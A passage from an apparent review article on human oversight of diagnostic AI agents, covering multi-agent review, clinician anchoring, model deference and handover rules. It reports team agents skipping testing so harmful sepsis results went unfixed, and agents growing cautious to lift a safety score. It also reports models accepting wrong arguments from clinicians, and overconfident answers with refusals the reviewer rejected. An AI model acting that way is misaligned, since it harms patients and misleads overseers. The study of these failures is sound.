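| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 58.9% | 71.3% | 41.5% | 60.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 53.3% | 68.1% | 41.3% | 67.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 53.9% | 69.5% | 37.4% | 53.5% |

The second opinion may not account for all of these large gains. The system also splits the task into three steps, which could help a single agent just as much. The first two reviewers appear to run on the same model, and the third reviews the case only when they disagree, so an error that both miss goes uncorrected. The detection score combines missed errors with false alarms, which a hospital would need to know separately.

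Ma and colleagues also note that ordinary text-similarity scores can be high even when a correction contains a serious mistake. A corrected sentence that attributes a patient's symptoms to hepatitis A looks very similar to the reference sentence, which attributes them to the parasite *Schistosoma mansoni*. They designed a score from 0 to 1 that gives extra weight to key medical terms. With the best model, MedGuards raised this score from 0.22 to 0.55. Many rewritten sentences probably still lacked the right term, and MedGuards has no agent that reviews them.

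Adding models can also make the answer worse. *Occam's Razor in AI-assisted complex diagnosis* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared five open models, each working alone, with two kinds of model team on 915 complex cases. All the models ran on a local server, as they might in a clinic with a poor internet connection. GPT-OSS-20B alone put the right diagnosis first in 51.6% of cases. The more elaborate team, which weighted its members' answers, did so in 46.9%, or about 43 fewer cases. The team also scored lower for safety, at 4.99 compared with 5.50.

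Cai and colleagues attribute the loss to weaker models diluting a strong model's answer. This is plausible, since Reitich's Llama lost accuracy in the same way after reading a weaker model's solutions. But the result is an argument against pooling answers from unequal models, not against review in general. A reviewer that could only ask for another test could not have outvoted the best model. The comparison also slightly favors the single model, because it was the best of five on the same cases.

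Voting has the same weakness on legal questions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the 90.5% of the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, so the right answer often lost the vote.

### Teams in which nobody checks the whole

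A team can also fail because each member leaves the checking to the others. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked Claude models to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. Either one agent did all the work, or a manager divided it among eight coders. Under the instructions, the program had to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient, but no program could do both.

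Programs written by teams missed more sepsis cases than programs written by a single agent. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the share of cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the team. The gap was 35 or 36 points for two versions of Opus and one to five points for the two weakest models. On a second task, recommending news articles, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, so the gap does not always grow as models get stronger.

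Team members ran the finished program on real data less often, so they discovered fewer harmful results. They were also less likely to fix the ones they discovered, often because the fault was outside their part of the work. The researchers tried six kinds of review, including three with instructions to look for safety problems, and none reliably closed the gap. Naming one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file, worked much better. The table shows the average gain over the plain team for all five models. The last column shows the share of that gain associated with more testing, discovery and fixing.

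| Arrangement | More sepsis cases caught | Share explained by checking |
|---|---|---|
| One agent alone | 24.1 points | 84% |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 points (not significant) | 74% |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 points | 76% |
| Team with a written safety specification | 15.2 points | 6% |
| Team with both a lead and a specification | 31.8 points | 62% |

The specification hardly changed how much the agents checked. Srinivasan and colleagues infer that it made the agents more cautious. Caution is an easy way to raise the safety score, because a program that treated everyone would catch every case of sepsis. The score therefore measures which mistakes a team was willing to accept, and is a poor measure of diagnostic skill.

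The agents were also writing software, but a diagnostic team could easily divide its work in the same way. One agent might take the history and another read the scans, with none checking whether the diagnosis explains all the findings. MAI-DxO assigns this check to its challenger, though a single model plays every role. The sepsis results suggest that one reviewer should be responsible for the final diagnosis and able to reopen any step or order a test.

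### How often doctors accept a wrong diagnosis

A doctor reviewing an agent's diagnosis can be misled by it. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to four groups. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 patients from a short text and at least one scan. One group worked unaided, and the other three each saw GPT-4's advice in a different format.

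| Format of the advice | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no advice | Radiologists giving GPT-4's wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 25–31% |
| Five ranked diagnoses with short reasons | 65% for the first, 80% for all five | 2.5 points (not significant) | 63–80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

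Radiologists did best with the step-by-step format, and Spitzer and colleagues conclude that visible reasoning helps doctors find and correct the model's errors. The evidence for this is mixed. GPT-4 was also more accurate when it reasoned step by step, so the radiologists who saw that format received better advice. The format kept its advantage after a statistical adjustment for whether the advice was correct, but it had no significant advantage in cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong. That comparison leaves out the cases in which advice mattered most.

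The figures for wrong advice are also less certain than they look, because GPT-4 was wrong on only four to seven of the 20 cases, depending on the format. Radiologists were also counted as following the advice whenever their diagnosis matched GPT-4's, even if they would have made the same mistake unaided. The result for the ranked list is still surprising, because a list of alternatives is a standard defense against anchoring. In three of the seven cases where GPT-4's first diagnosis was wrong, the right one was further down the list.

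Training may not solve the problem. Amoei and colleagues cite a randomized trial by Qazi and colleagues in which physicians with 20 hours of training in the use of AI still lost 14 to 18 percentage points of accuracy when the model's recommendations were wrong. The rate at which doctors accept a wrong diagnosis varies widely. In the radiology experiment alone, it ranged from a quarter to four-fifths, depending on how the model presented its answer.

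### How a model responds to a doctor's argument

Clinicians' reasoning can also sway models. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) tested eight models in 21 configurations on 61 difficult published cases. When the prompt included an expert's reasoning, the models listed the correct diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often. When it included the reasoning of a clinician who had missed the diagnosis, they listed it 5.4 points less often on average. GPT-4o lost almost 30 points and Gemini 3 Pro almost none. The gain from expert reasoning overstates how much the models learned from it, because the expert's list contained the correct diagnosis and a model could copy it.

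In a second test, the models chose a diagnosis and then read an argument against it. Lopez and colleagues counted how often a wrong model accepted the correct diagnosis and how often a right model accepted a plausible wrong one. These are correction and corruption rates for a model under outside criticism. Applying them to the middle column of the invented audit, where the clinician alone is right in 60 cases and the model alone in 80, shows what they could mean in practice:

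| Model | Accepts a correct argument | Accepts a wrong argument | Errors corrected, of 60 | Right diagnoses lost, of 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 97% | 60 | 78 |
| GPT-5 without extended reasoning | 86% | 46% | 52 | 37 |
| GPT-5 with extended reasoning | 26% | 6% | 16 | 5 |

GPT-4o defers to nearly every reviewer, so the clinician's review would leave it with 18 more errors. GPT-5 would have 15 fewer errors without extended reasoning and 11 fewer with it. Extended reasoning helps the model keep correct diagnoses, but it also makes the model reject most valid corrections. A doctor reviewing such a model should be able to overrule it without having to persuade it. These rates come only from cases in which the correct diagnosis was on the model's list, and they may not hold when it is missing.

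Giving reasons had opposite effects on different models. GPT-5 without extended reasoning abandoned a right diagnosis in 46% of cases when the wrong argument came with reasons, and in 17% when it was a bare assertion. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 43% of cases with reasons and 74% without. Developers would have to test how their own model responds before deciding whether a reviewer's comments should include reasons.

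Two simple measures reduced the harm. In three models, adding a sentence in which the clinician admitted to being unsure recovered most or all of the accuracy lost to bad reasoning and kept the benefit of good reasoning. The researchers also ran each case 20 times and kept only the next steps that appeared in more than half of the runs. Models repeated 32% of the clinician's potentially fatal suggestions at least once, but only 5% remained after this filter. The filter also removed about a fifth of the helpful suggestions. GPT-4o still repeated 30% of the potentially fatal suggestions even with the filter, because it made the same mistake in most runs.

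The order of the opinions also matters. Amoei and colleagues also cite an analysis of 58 cases from another trial, in which the model repeated every diagnosis on the clinician's list in 48% of cases when it answered second and in 3% when it answered first. Lopez and colleagues recommend that easily swayed models answer first, whereas Amoei and colleagues want the clinician to answer first or at the same time. The agent and the clinician can meet both aims by each recording a diagnosis before seeing the other's.

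### A human and a model in the same loop

In a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *How can a human-in-the-loop feedback mechanism improve the accuracy and reliability*, Meijer (2026) tried both a model and a human as reviewers. Gemini 2.5 Flash extracted the main diagnosis from hospital discharge summaries in three rounds of 50. A reviewer marked each answer and commented on the errors, and another agent used the comments to improve the instructions for the next round. The reviewer was Gemini 2.5 Flash in one version and Meijer, a computer science student with no clinical training, in the other.

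| Reviewer | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Average length of a comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 68% | 78% | 76% | 99 characters |
| Meijer | 62% | 64% | 78% | 305 characters |

We can't tell from the scores which reviewer was better, because each reviewer marked the answers in its own version of the experiment. Each round also used new patients, so round 3 may have been easier. In round 1 the model had the same summaries and instructions under both reviewers, so the human probably marked more strictly, which would explain the difference of three answers. Both reviewers could see the hospital's billing code for the diagnosis, so the experiment tests how well they explained a known error, not whether they would have found it.

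Longer explanations from Meijer, the human reviewer, led to a rule that the reviewing model's comments had not produced. In one case, Gemini had answered "cholangitis", an infection of the bile ducts, for a patient whose main diagnosis was a bloodstream infection. Meijer explained that Gemini had named the local infection and missed the condition affecting the whole body. The new instructions told Gemini not to return a contributing cause, and in later rounds it more often named the bloodstream infection. Meijer also judged about 10% of the reference codes to be wrong or too vague, so a reviewer who simply enforces the reference answer will sometimes teach the agent a mistake.

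### When the agent should stop and hand over

*The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of independence for medical agents. At the lowest level, a clinician confirms every decision. At the middle level, a clinician reviews the agent's work and can override it. At the highest level, which no current system fully reaches, the agent works alone and calls a human only for exceptions. This requires the agent to recognize the exceptions, and the evidence that agents can do so is poor.

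In the Delft study, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a confidence of at least 90% for 88% of its answers, but only 74% of those answers were right. Sending the tenth of answers with the lowest confidence to a human would have caught about 13% of the errors, hardly more than the 10% expected from a random tenth. The model declined to give a diagnosis 63 times in 750, and its reviewer agreed with only 25 of these refusals. In *ClinEdge*, the systems' responses to the cases they failed never included an expression of doubt, a request for a better image or a refusal to answer.

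Handover rules should therefore rest on events that software or a doctor can observe. The most urgent is suspicion of a disease that could do permanent harm before the next chance to correct the diagnosis. An agent that suspects giant cell arteritis should call a doctor at once, however likely it thinks migraine is. An agent should also hand over the case when another attempt would only reread the same evidence, since unaided review rarely corrects much, or when it needs a test it can't order.

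Disagreement with an independent reviewer, or between fresh attempts, is another reason to hand over a case. Sharma and colleagues found that the same system sometimes gave a different answer to the same case on another day. Such instability is a useful warning, but a consistent answer is only weak evidence of a correct one, because models repeat many of their errors. Amoei and colleagues would also hand over rare and atypical cases, and any case where a citation doesn't support its claim. No trial has yet compared sets of handover rules in patients.

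The clinician then needs to see more than the latest diagnosis. The evidence for each part of the record is indirect:

| What to show | Why it should help | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected diagnoses, with the finding that ruled each one out | A doctor can spot a disease that the agent dismissed for a bad reason | In the radiology experiment, a ranked list with short reasons did not significantly improve accuracy |
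| Findings that conflict with the diagnosis, in their original wording | GPT-5 often mentioned a decisive finding in *MedEinst* and then gave it too little weight or explained it away | That test had no doctors, so it can't show whether they would notice |
| Changes between attempts, and the evidence behind each | A change after a new test result deserves more trust than one after a self-critique | None of these trials gave doctors such a history |

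For the patient with the three-week headache, a useful record would show that the agent first suspected migraine, then changed to tension-type headache without any new test. It would also show that the agent never considered GCA or asked about jaw pain, scalp tenderness or vision. A doctor could act on that in seconds. The software would have to use a fixed headache checklist to identify the missing questions, because an agent that has never thought of GCA can't report that it failed to ask about it.

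### Rules on human oversight

The EU's 2024 AI Act treats AI-based diagnostic software as high-risk if medical-device law requires an outside body to assess it. Developers must enable the people who oversee such a system to understand its limits, stay alert to over-reliance, override its output and stop it. If the system continues to learn in use, developers must also reduce the risk that biased outputs influence its later inputs. This duty could cover an agent that stores lessons from earlier patients, but probably not a retry within one consultation. The original text applied these duties to medical devices from August 2027, but the European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, so the date may have changed. In the United States, a 2016 law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that health professionals can independently review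 the basis for the software's advice. The exemption doesn't cover software that analyzes medical images. For AI software that does count as a device, the Food and Drug Administration issued non-binding draft guidance on January 7, 2025, on managing it throughout its life. Amoei and colleagues point out that official guidance calls for a human overseer, but seldom specifies at which step that person should come in or how a hospital could check that the oversight works.
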